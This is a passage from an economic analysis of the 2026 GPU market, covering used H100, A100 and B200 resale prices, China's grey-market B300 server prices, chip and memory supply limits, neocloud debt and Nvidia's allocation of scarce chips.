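P is the price of a used GPU, aₘ is a constant for each model, dₜ is the effect of the month, and e is the remainder. The constant stops the index from rising just because sellers list more H200s and fewer A100s. The equation does not account for wear, warranty or whether a server comes with the GPU, so a change in any of these could move the index. Barkr also mixes public listings with its private record of deals and does not give the proportions.

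Barkr probably goes too far in concluding from its index that resale prices have separated from rents. H100 rents were still 60% to 70% below their peak when the index hit its record, but that peak was an on-demand price that few large customers paid. One-year contract rents had been rising since October 2025, and the index began rising after December, with its largest monthly gain, 7.65%, in March. Resale prices did hold up better than rents in early 2025, but the two markets seem to have turned within a few months of each other. Barkr also sells valuations to lenders, who would like GPUs to be predictable collateral.

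### What a used H100 is worth

Estimates of 2026 resale prices differ widely. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built the DumpsterCluster from discarded hardware, give a single secondary-market price for March. Compute Exchange, a marketplace that started selling used GPUs in July, publishes ranges based on supplier quotes and broker data, which IntuitionLabs collected.

| Estimate | Date | Product | Price per GPU |
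|---|---|---|---|
| Introl | December 2025 | Two to three years old | $12,500–19,600 |
| Cao and colleagues | March 2026 | GPU only | $18,500 |
| Philpot | Early 2026 | Used eight-GPU server | $18,750–22,500 |
| Barkr | March 2026 | 80 GB H100 | $25,000–30,000 |
| Compute Exchange | Third quarter of 2026 | Used card (PCIe) | $16,000–20,000 |
| Compute Exchange | Third quarter of 2026 | Used module (SXM5) | $22,000–27,000 |

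Some of the price spread comes from whether the chip is an SXM module or a PCIe card. Data centers prefer the modules, which have faster links, and Compute Exchange's price range for them is about a third higher. Hobbyists prefer the cards because most people have no machine that takes the modules. One forum commenter in August 2026 had seen A100 modules for as little as $2,500, while a seller had asked $4,500 for an A100 card the year before.

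Warranties often cover only the original buyer. Examples include the reseller ServerMonkey's warranty and the three-year warranty from its competitor Alta Technologies. A later buyer without a new warranty bears the risk of a faulty chip. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used GPUs, rejected the unsuitable ones and installed 10% more than they needed. Resellers do similar tests and charge for them. Philpot finds that refurbished H100s, which come tested and sometimes with a new warranty, sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than GPUs sold as is. If he means points of the new price, the difference is $3,750 to $6,250 on a GPU that costs $25,000 new.

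Most companies want whole servers. Barkr's early transaction data suggest that eight-GPU servers sell about four times faster than single cards, so a seller of single cards may have to accept less or wait longer. Barkr also values a server more highly when it is already running in a data center with a secure power supply, so part of that price is for the electricity connection. This could help explain why Barkr's price for one H100 is higher than Philpot's per-GPU price for a complete used server, even though the server includes processors, memory and networking.

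An owner who had paid Nvidia $25,000 for an H100 would have broken even or made up to $5,000 at Barkr's prices, but lost $6,500 at the price Cao and colleagues give. Owners of complete servers would have done worse. SemiAnalysis put the 2023 cost of a new H100 server at about $34,000 per GPU. An owner who paid that much would have lost 34% to 45% at Philpot's prices, before counting the income the server had earned.

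Prices for the A100 are even more scattered, from $1,900 for a 40 GB unit on eBay to $18,900 for an 80 GB card from a commercial seller. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the eBay prices of the 40 GB version:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price of $12,000, t is the age in months, τ is a time scale of 61.7 months, and β is 4.66. Because β is above 1, the chip loses value faster as it ages. The curve fits past prices closely, but it implies a price of about $1,000 by August 2026. That month, a Reddit commenter reported A100s selling on eBay for $2,000 to $4,000. One comment is weak evidence, but Silicon Data's figure of 25% of launch price, or $3,000, falls within that range. The 2026 shortage seems to have interrupted the A100's decline, but owners who had bought new were still far from reselling at a profit.

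### When the price of a new chip rises

A used chip can also gain value because its replacement costs more. The clearest case is the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card with 96 GB of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Nvidia announced it in March 2025, and it went on sale in April at $8,565, according to Nasir's *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*. Nvidia's US store raised the price to $13,250 in June 2026 and to $16,000 in August, 87% above the launch price. Nvidia gave no reason, but memory prices had risen steeply.

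Other shops were slower to raise prices. In August, Newegg still sold the card for $13,998 and B&H for $15,499. An early buyer competing with new cards at $14,000 could have made a profit if the discount for a used card was less than 39%. Introl puts certified refurbished servers at 30% to 40% below new, so most early buyers could probably have sold at a gain, though a smaller one than a calculation from the list price would give. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, benefited without reselling its chips. It told The New Indian Express that it had bought much of its fleet before prices rose and was passing the savings on to customers.

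Something similar happened to Blackwell data-center chips, though the size of the gain is uncertain. Silicon Data put the value of a used B200 at 158% of its launch price, but Nvidia never announced that price. Based on the estimates of $30,000 to $40,000 that Epoch AI collected, a used B200 would have been worth $47,000 to $63,000. *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of the GPU marketplace Stoa, shows $43,860, which would be a gain of 10% to 46%. It also shows $67,400 per GPU for the GB200 rack version, about 40% to 50% more than SemiAnalysis' estimate of the original price. Stoa labels its prices "illustrative", so they are a rough check at best, but they also suggest that the chips gained value. Rental prices rose too. A B200 cost about 30% more to rent in mid-September than at the start of the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%*.

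The evidence that Hopper chips resell for more than their buyers paid is weaker. Stoa's H200 price is $33,850, above the $25,000 to $30,000 that Nvidia received per Hopper GPU on average. The H200 probably cost more than that average when new, so an owner who resold one might have made little or nothing. Philpot found that H100 retail prices stayed between $25,000 and $40,000 from mid-2024 into early 2026, with no rise that would have lifted used prices.

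In November, after the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, sellers offered thousands of B300s, according to Stan (2026) in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Data centers that rent to Chinese companies had planned to use these chips. *AI Chip Lifespans*, an analysis from Princeton's CITP, warns about this kind of surge because used prices drop abruptly when supply arrives faster than buyers further down the chain can absorb it. The sale prices of these B300s are not public, so the size of any drop is unknown.

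Resale premiums on gaming cards can shrink quickly. The RTX 5090 launched at about $2,000 in January 2025, and a Canadian reseller was asking up to $7,000 for one in November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?* reports that prices on the secondary market had just fallen about 21% in two weeks.

### China

Chinese buyers cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips, so prices in China are set differently. Shanghai Metals Market (SMM) collects quotes for whole servers. The dollar figures below are converted at 6.722 yuan to the dollar, the rate 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%* (2026) gave on September 17.

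In September a seller offered an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, or about $506,000. Stoa's August figure for a new eight-GPU H100 server was $243,400, less than half that price, and Philpot's used servers cost around a third of it. SMM warns that one quote cannot represent the market.

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits on China, so it has no real US price. SMM found a new server with eight 96 GB H20s priced at 2.4 million yuan ($357,000), and a branded one with 141 GB H20s and a three-year warranty at 3.25 million yuan ($483,000). Even the cheaper one cost 47% more than a new server with full-strength H100s in the United States.

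SMM reports that the price of whole H200 servers had risen for three months in a row, but gives no figure. It puts the rent at about 134,000 yuan ($19,900) a month per server. The H100 server's price was 40 times the highest monthly rent SMM had seen for that model in the Yangtze River Delta, 85,000 yuan. At the same multiple, an H200 server would cost about 5.4 million yuan (around $800,000), but this estimate is very rough because it relies on a single H100 quote.

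The 40-month multiple is itself a reason for caution. That H100 rent is about $2.20 per GPU-hour, less than the $2.74 that neocloud customers paid in October. At $2.74, an American server costing $243,400 would earn back its price in about 15 months, before running costs. A Chinese buyer who pays 40 months' rent may expect rents to rise or place a high value on access that nobody can cut off. It is also possible that the seller was asking too much.

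B300 server prices rose much faster. The table combines asking prices from 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), a magazine investigation of the Shenzhen trade, and earlier press reports gathered in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

| Date | Yuan per server | Dollars per server |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million | $0.6 million |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million | $0.8–1.0 million |
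| June 2026 | Over 8 million | $1.2 million |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million | $2.2 million |
| October 10, 2026 | Over 17 million | $2.5 million |
| Late November 2026 | 22 million | $3.3 million |

The server's factory price was about $550,000, so Chinese buyers in late 2025 paid little more than that, although direct exports were already illegal. The ban alone did not create a huge premium. Prices, including those of older hardware, rose as demand grew everywhere and smuggling became harder. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

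US prices suggest that most of the B300 premium is specific to China. American listings for similar servers ranged from $770,000 to $1.2 million in early December, according to Freedom Bunker. If those prices reflect scarcity alone, scarcity adds $220,000 to $650,000 to the factory price, and China's restrictions add another $2.1 million to $2.5 million. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives a lower US price of $500,000 to $600,000, which would make the Chinese share even larger. The November rule also widened the gap between the two markets by bringing used B300s onto the market elsewhere, while Chinese sellers held out for 22 million yuan.

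The first buyer does not keep all of this money, because smugglers want payment for the risk of seizure and prosecution, and each middleman takes a cut. Many offers may not be real. 财经杂志 followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300s and waited outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying. The 40 to 50 people he found there were all middlemen, and after two months he had not closed a deal. When many brokers advertise the same server, one seller's asking price can be mistaken for the market price. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* adds that some sellers may be scammers. Still, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at about 22 million yuan for weeks, and Ferreira reports offers of up to $3.4 million, so B300s very probably do sell for far more in China than elsewhere, even if few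 buyers pay that much.

### Reselling a lease

A company can also profit by subletting part or all of a GPU cluster it rents. Suppose a startup rented 64 H100s for a year in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour each, and sublet them in March at the new one-year price of $2.35. It would make about $210,000 over the remaining seven months. Some leases may forbid subletting. SemiAnalysis offers only anecdotes of it, so nobody knows how common it is.

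When a lease ends, the owner benefits from higher rents. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two to three years earlier, some through 2028. One-year contracts cost about $2.80 to $3.05 an hour when the original contracts were signed and $2.35 in March 2026. If the original contracts were at those rates, these customers were paying 19% to 30% above the current price to keep their machines. That would make sense if moving a running system is expensive and other providers have nothing to rent. But multi-year contracts usually cost less per hour than one-year contracts, so the true difference may be smaller.

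Introl reports that customers of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, immediately took over H100s from expired 2022 contracts at 95% of the original price. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the company had renewed A100 contracts into 2029 by August 2026. These signed deals are better evidence than asking prices, although CoreWeave chooses which ones to publicize. They can also be reconciled with Silicon Data's figures. A six-year-old A100 can earn close to its old rent and still sell for a quarter of its launch price, because a buyer pays only for the few years it has left.

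### What data would settle it

Deals between companies are private, and SemiAnalysis noted in July that there was no active derivatives market to indicate what a GPU would be worth later. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) covered the launch of a marketplace that matches buyers with suppliers. Compute Exchange could help by publishing the prices they agree on.

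A useful record of resales would give the date, country and quantity of each sale, and the chip's model, memory, form factor, age and remaining warranty. It would also show whether the price included a server, networking or data center space, and what the seller originally paid, which no public source gives. With both prices, analysts could build a repeat-sales index, as economists do for houses, by comparing two sales of the same machine. They could then measure the resale premium directly, without guessing Nvidia's launch prices.

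Answering this would take data from many sales, because prices for the same chip can vary widely. Centrum.cz found completed Czech auctions for the RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card that people also use to run AI models at home. One sold for 20,296 koruna in May 2026, within the previous summer's range of 17,800 to 22,700, and another sold for 35,755 in June, well above that range.

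## Why has supply not caught up with demand?

High rents and resale prices give chipmakers a reason to make more GPUs, and they are doing so. But new factories take years to build, and when companies planned the capacity that opened in 2026, the outlook was different. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers in late 2025 still expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

### Wafers and the machines that print them

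TSMC makes almost all frontier accelerators. It names its manufacturing processes in nanometers, though the number now identifies a generation rather than a physical size. Blackwell chips use a process from the 5-nanometer family, and Vera Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process.

TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way worldwide, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the company's October call with investors. Most of the new factories will open too late to help in the next year. The building for the second Arizona factory is finished, and TSMC expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027. On the call, TSMC announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, which should start production roughly 15 to 20 months later, in the first half of 2028. A 3-nanometer factory in Japan is also expected in 2028, according to *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

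TSMC can get some 3-nanometer wafers sooner by converting older lines. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that it is already converting 5-nanometer equipment. The 3-nanometer share of its revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while the 5-nanometer share fell from 36% to 28%. Newer chips also cost more, so the shift in wafers was probably smaller than the shift in revenue. A converted line stops making chips like Blackwell, so part of the gain in Rubin supply is offset by a reduced supply of older GPUs.

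TSMC probably has enough money to invest more, given its gross margin of 66%, but it would bear the loss if demand fell before a new factory opened. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027.

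New factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026. In its second-quarter report, ASML (2026) said it would add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% in 2028, or about 85 machines and then 110. By October it had concluded that even this would not fully meet demand. Customers are placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2030.

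ASML is also making the machines faster. A model due in early 2027 prints 260 wafers an hour instead of 230. If all 85 machines in 2027 were the new model, they would add 48% more printing capacity than the 2026 machines, compared with 31% if only the number of machines increased. Upgrade kits for machines already in use can add capacity sooner than new machines. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, so not all of this capacity goes to processors.

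### Packaging and memory

Packaging currently seems to limit supply less than wafers do. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October that demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and that TSMC would ensure enough capacity. TSMC has a reason to reassure customers, who could take some of this work to Intel.

Packages are also getting bigger. 周 reports that TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that at least 98% of them work. TSMC therefore has little left to gain from reducing failures and needs more plant to make more packages. It plans to make packages of 14 reticles, with room for 20 stacks of memory, by 2028. Each would take up two and a half times as much area, so the same plant capacity would produce about 40% as many, though each could do more computing.

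Memory has been a bigger problem. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. HBM is also made of DRAM, so these companies have to divide their factory capacity between HBM for GPUs and ordinary memory. AI servers need both, because their general-purpose processors use ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for the two main types of ordinary DRAM were on course to reach about five times their year-earlier level for DDR5, and about four times for LPDDR5, in the first quarter of 2026.

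Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, thinks the memory shortage may end within a year and the wafer shortage may ease in 2028 or 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾與博通執行長示警 融資恐成AI發展最大瓶頸*. He still expects demand to exceed supply until 2029 or 2030. ASML's largest customers expect their shortages to last through at least 2028. Memory makers are expanding, since ASML expects its memory-related equipment sales to grow by about 75% in 2026, but factories take time to turn new machines into finished chips.

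### How memory prices raised rents

After memory prices jumped in January 2026, server makers protected their margins by raising prices by more than their costs had risen. A neocloud that had already agreed on a rent with its customer could not pass on the increase.

A neocloud that spends $50,000 per GPU on a cluster and earns $15,000 per GPU each year for five years, after running costs, would get a return of about 15% a year. This is in line with SemiAnalysis' remark that long contracts usually return in the teens. If the cluster cost 15% more and rents didn't change, the return would fall below 10%. CoreWeave was paying 9.75% on new debt at the start of the year, so a neocloud borrowing at that rate would make almost nothing. Rent would have to rise by 26 cents per GPU-hour to restore the original return.

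SemiAnalysis attributes part of the rise in rents to delayed and dropped clusters, but the timing only partly fits. The midpoint of its one-year H100 price rose 8 cents between October and January and another 57 cents by March, so most of the increase came after memory prices jumped. But customers were also renting the last spare GPUs in January and February, and a cluster dropped in January would probably not have been running by then. In the spring, lead times for new Blackwell clusters ran into June and July. The missing clusters therefore probably mattered more from late spring onward. SemiAnalysis does not estimate how many clusters were delayed or dropped.

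As prices rose, some neoclouds expected further increases and hurried to order hardware, which added to the queue for servers.

Server makers announced another round of price increases in August. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* reports that many systems shipping in early 2027, including Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin, will cost over 15% more, with the increase depending on how much memory they contain. This should cause fewer cancellations than the first round if rents stay near their November level. A B200 then rented for over $9 an hour on short terms, and 26 cents an hour matters much less at that price than at $2.

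### Space and power

Servers need a building, cooling and a power connection before they can run. SemiAnalysis found in the spring that customers had already booked all the GPU capacity due to open before August or September. Prices for data center space and gas turbines had risen too. The Business Times lists project delays, labor shortages and local opposition among the things holding up construction.

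The delays have made contracts harder to finance. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports that Oracle issued a force majeure notice in September so it could postpone payments if a large data center in New Mexico was late. One hedge fund refused to finance a project because the customer could leave if the project ran more than three months late.

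Announced plans are a poor guide to how much capacity will open. SpaceX aims for 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and about 10 more in 2027, at a cost of around $390 billion, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). The four largest cloud companies have 20 to 24 gigawatts between them, and the five largest listed neoclouds have 1.5 to 2.5, according to Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*, which draws on The Economist. By SemiAnalysis' conversion, the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 would power about 4.8 million GB300 GPUs, roughly half a year of Nvidia's data-center sales at the current rate. SpaceX would therefore have to outbid many other buyers even if it found the electricity.

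### How fast compute can grow

Dwarkesh Patel, in a blog post that he gave himself two hours to write, estimates that AI computing capacity grows about threefold a year:

1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3.0

The 1.4 comes from better chip technology, the 1.2 from new factories, and the 1.8 from the growing share of advanced wafers going to AI instead of phones and other devices.

The figure of 1.4-fold a year is about right for Nvidia. The 16-bit speed of its GPUs rose about 13-fold between the A100 and Rubin, but a Rubin GPU uses two large processor dies where an A100 uses one. For a similar amount of silicon, speed therefore rose 6.5-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

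The annual growth factor of 1.2 depends on ASML, which makes EUV machines. Patel expects the supply of these machines to limit factory growth through at least 2030. If the 65 machines planned for 2026 increase the world's total by 20%, that total was about 325 at the start of the year. Another 85 machines would add 22% in 2027, and 110 more would add 23% in 2028. ASML's planned expansion would therefore keep growth near its current rate, with faster machines and upgrades adding a little.

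The 1.8-fold increase cannot continue, because AI's share of the wafers cannot exceed 100%. Patel expects AI to go from 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer production to 86% by the end of 2027, which is only a 1.4-fold increase. Taking all the remaining production would multiply AI's share by at most another 1.16. TSMC's revenue shows a similar limit. High-performance computing, a category broader than AI, supplied 68% of it in the third quarter and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If computing replaced all smartphone revenue, its share would get a one-time 1.3-fold increase.

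Without the factor of 1.8 from the rising share, production grows 1.7-fold a year. Growth in the total number of chips in use slows more gradually, because the total includes chips made in earlier years. The table assumes that production had been growing threefold a year for a long time before the share stopped rising, and that owners retire no chips.

| Year | Growth in production | Growth in compute in use |
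|---|---|---|
| Before the share stops rising | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First year after | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Second year after | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Third year after | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The slowdown could come later or be milder than this. TSMC plans to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, and AI chips could start displacing phone chips there too. But 2-nanometer factories also need EUV machines, so the supply of those machines would still limit production.

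Measured growth has been close to Patel's figure. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The large neoclouds have roughly doubled their capacity in gigawatts each year, and their computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more work per watt.

### Why demand has grown faster

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand in early 2026 to image and video generators, such as Seedance and Nano Banana, and to AI agents, especially for programming. Agents work through many steps and often run in parallel, so they use far more tokens than conversations do. SemiAnalysis spends heavily on these tools and thinks they return several times what they cost. If other customers see similar returns, GPU rents could rise a lot before many of them cut back.

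The labs' revenue has risen accordingly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, and Patel expects it to reach $100 billion to $150 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI's reached $50 billion in September, according to 李 in *博通CEO：许多AI投资者如同赌场赌徒，AI发展最大制约因素是资本*.

Patel notes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year while the labs' compute has grown only threefold. The labs can close that gap by raising their margins, using a larger share of their GPUs for inference, or passing on higher compute prices. Patel guesses that Anthropic's margin rose from 40% in 2025 to over 80% on its newest models. If so, each dollar spent on running those models brings in at least $5, up from $1.67. Tripling both revenue per dollar spent and compute would give ninefold growth, so higher margins alone could account for most of the gap. OpenAI's inference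 share has also risen, from about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 to perhaps half.

This means that GPUs cost the labs little relative to the revenue they generate. For Anthropic's revenue to grow tenfold again on three times the compute, its margin would have to reach about 94%, which Patel considers implausible. He concludes that if revenue keeps growing at that rate, compute will have to become much more expensive. He suggests that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job would rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the spot price he gives. At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour, the multiple is closer to 10.

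There are good reasons to doubt that rents will get near this. One reader replied to Patel that the price would fall as coding agents became common, and that human trials in fields such as drug development would still take as long as they do now. Cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the labs can charge. Tan says that many companies are still experimenting with AI and using up tokens quickly without becoming more productive.

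Patel thinks computing power has fewer substitutes than metals do and that its supply responds more slowly. He contrasts it with a bet the economist Julian Simon won in 1990, that the prices of several metals would fall despite growing demand. Patel's view seems right for the next two or three years, given TSMC's and ASML's schedules.

### Debt and the credit squeeze

The five largest listed neoclouds, CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific, had combined revenue of about $18 billion over the past year. Together they owe about $61 billion, four times as much as a year ago. None of the five makes an operating profit, according to Dagens PS. Interest equals about a fifth of Nebius' revenue and a quarter of CoreWeave's.

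In a typical GPU loan, according to Chuang and Liu, the neocloud repays the lender from its customers' rent and pledges the customer contracts, and often the chips, as security. The lender therefore has to judge whether the customers will keep paying and what the chips will be worth if the payments stop. Mike Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares, said in September that nobody had been able to explain to him how fast GPUs lose value. Ares later said it would stay out of these loans.

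Lending for data centers tightened sharply in October and November. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private equity executives, and Infobae reports that all of them found it much harder to raise money than a few months earlier. Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds rose from under 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7%, and Bloomberg counted at least 18 financings with double-digit yields. CoreWeave's bonds, which had paid 9.75%, now yield over 15%, according to Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA no son los chips*. Arkady Volozh, the chief executive of Nebius, said some debt markets had temporarily dried up but that Nebius had enough money for its planned expansion, Asianet Newsable reported.

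Loans for buying chips have been hit hardest. The news site Semafor found lenders offering existing loans at steep discounts because investors fear the chips will stop being useful before the loans are repaid. Few lenders will make a new loan at full price when they can buy a similar one for less.

Lenders can also advance less money against the same chips, which may matter more than the interest rate. If a GPU in a finished cluster costs $57,500 and a lender advances 80% of that, the neocloud needs $11,500 of its own money per GPU, so $1 billion of its own money pays for about 87,000 GPUs. If the lender advances only 60%, the same $1 billion pays for half as many. Chuang and Liu expect banks to underwrite more conservatively and ask for larger reserves, which would have a similar effect.

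Nvidia has helped some neoclouds borrow by promising to buy any computing capacity they cannot rent out. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia reduced these commitments from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them take effect only if the neocloud secures financing. Neoclouds that cannot get a loan without the guarantee may now be unable to get either.

Companies with strong credit can still borrow large sums. AI companies raised $466 billion in debt in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. In late October, SpaceX obtained about $40 billion for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* describes the deal as a five-year lease that SpaceX must keep paying even if the chips break or become obsolete. The lenders mainly worry that SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could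 repossess them.

Weaker companies can sometimes borrow on a customer's credit. Waters reports that two banks are arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and a contract with Meta, while CoreWeave's own 2031 bonds yield about 18%.

### Did the credit squeeze raise rents?

If neoclouds cannot finance new clusters, fewer GPUs reach the rental market and rents should rise. Some of this year's increase could therefore reflect a shortage of capital as well as chips. Tan has said that capital may now be the industry's largest constraint, ahead of chips, memory and power.

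The timing suggests that tighter credit did not cause most of the increase in rents. Rents climbed in the spring, when CoreWeave could still borrow at under 10%, and lenders became much stricter only in October and November. During November, contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell by 10%. Since a cluster takes months to build, stricter lending would mostly affect rents in 2027.

The direct cost of higher interest rates is also too small to explain the rise in rental prices. Raising the rate on a five-year loan for the $57,500 GPU from 9.75% to 15% adds about 24 cents an hour to the rent needed to repay it, while Ornn's price for a B200 rose by $2.64 an hour between early March and late April.

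The best evidence that demand outgrew supply is that GPU sales rose along with rents. Nvidia's data-center sales more than doubled in the year to October, and nearly tripled outside the hyperscalers. If a lack of credit had caused the shortage, sales would have slowed as rents rose.

Credit can still affect rents by changing who owns the GPUs. As long as Nvidia sells everything it can make, chips that a neocloud cannot get a loan to buy go to a richer buyer, and the total number does not change. But a hyperscaler may keep the GPUs for its own products, which would leave fewer for startups to rent. Even the mass neocloud failures that Musk has predicted would have a smaller effect than they might seem to, because lenders would want to rent out or sell the GPUs they repossessed.

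Falling rents would also make borrowing harder. 世界新聞網's *美擴大AI限制 高槓桿算力租賃 面臨清算* reports that neoclouds that had served Chinese customers are trying to sell that capacity in the United States and Europe after the new US restrictions. It says rents are plunging as a result, and that lenders will respond by lending less. H200 and B200 rents were still rising in late November, so the plunge was not general. The risk is more serious for neoclouds that have lost their Chinese contracts and still have loans to repay.

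The labs have made large commitments to some companies that now find it hard to borrow. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online (2026). Nscale's debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion between June and September. It has since postponed its stock market listing to December because potential lenders for its Anthropic data center want tougher terms. If that data center opens late, Anthropic will have to rent the missing GPUs elsewhere, competing with smaller customers.

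## Why does Nvidia not charge whatever the market will bear?

If a buyer can immediately resell a new GPU for more than they paid, Nvidia could have charged more for it. Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and Nvidia sells it for $30,000. The market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly as many chips as Nvidia has, is $45,000. Nvidia earns $22,500 per chip and the first buyer gains $15,000. Because factories cannot make more chips this year at any price, Nvidia could charge $45,000, sell just as many, and earn another $15,000 per chip, or $15 billion on a million chips.

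Economists call this kind of income scarcity rent, which is money earned above cost because supply cannot expand, whoever receives it. Using the earlier B200 figures of a $35,000 price and a $6,400 production cost, Nvidia kept 58% of the gap between cost and resale value at Silicon Data's September valuation, or 76% at Stoa's lower price. But the earliest B200 buyers ordered while rental rates were falling, and few people expected such a strong recovery, so much of their gain was luck. The resale premiums on H100s in late 2023 are a clearer case of a price set too low.

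Nvidia has given a hint of how far its prices are below the clearing level. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that customers' forecasts implied that sales would double in the fiscal year starting in late January 2027, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. Customers therefore want about 18% more than Nvidia can deliver. The price increase that would close the gap depends on how sensitive buyers are to price:

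P* / P = (D / S)^(1/ε)

P* is the clearing price, P the current price, D/S the ratio of demand to supply (here 1.18), and ε the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises 1%. To clear the market, the price has to rise 18% if ε is 1 and about 50% if ε is 0.4, as in the example above. Nobody knows ε, and the forecasts may be inflated, because customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need.

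### Huang's queue

In April 2026 Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia fills orders for scarce GPUs first in, first out. Nvidia works out a forecast with each customer, but the customer gets a place in line only by sending a purchase order. If a customer's data center is not ready, Nvidia may serve another customer first to keep its own production moving. Huang said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, which he called "a bad business practice", and that it keeps to a quoted price even if demand soars. He confirmed that he had dinner with Larry Ellison of Oracle and Elon Musk but denied that they had begged him for GPUs, saying they only had to place an order.

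Some of Huang's other remarks are hard to reconcile with a simple queue. Later in the same interview he said that Nvidia makes sure American labs are the first to hear about its new technology and "have the first chance to buy it". In February 2024 he told investors that Nvidia tries to allocate fairly, and that the big cloud companies know their allocations and delivery times in advance (Robison 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). That sounds more like a reservation system, at least for the largest customers.

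In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, the blogger thezvi, who has no inside information and owns Nvidia shares, does not believe that Nvidia fills orders first-in, first-out. He argues that a seller with no favorites would raise its prices, and that strictly following the queue would have sent the chips to different buyers. He may be right, but only Nvidia has the order and delivery dates needed to check.

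Patel also raised a common suspicion that Nvidia steers GPUs to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to avoid depending on a few giant customers. Huang said the premise was wrong. Yet he had just said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nebius and Nscale would not be where they are. When Patel asked him to reconcile these statements, Huang said that neoclouds come to Nvidia for help, and that Nvidia invests in those with a business plan and expertise. Both statements could be true if Nvidia treats buyers in the queue equally but its investments affect which companies can afford to join.

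Nvidia has a clear motive to favor neoclouds. In Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, calls them Nvidia's biggest sustained bet because they will not try to build competing chips. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, has a similar theory. The summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* says Huang is bankrolling neoclouds "to engineer a multipolar world".

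Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. Growth rates reported by Tom's Hardware imply that customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 44% of data-center sales in the quarter to October 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. But demand from these customers has grown quickly, so filling orders first come, first served could have produced the same shift.

When Huang resigned in November, Nvidia's new chair said the board expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. The company has not announced any change to how it allocates chips.

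### Why a seller might hold its price down

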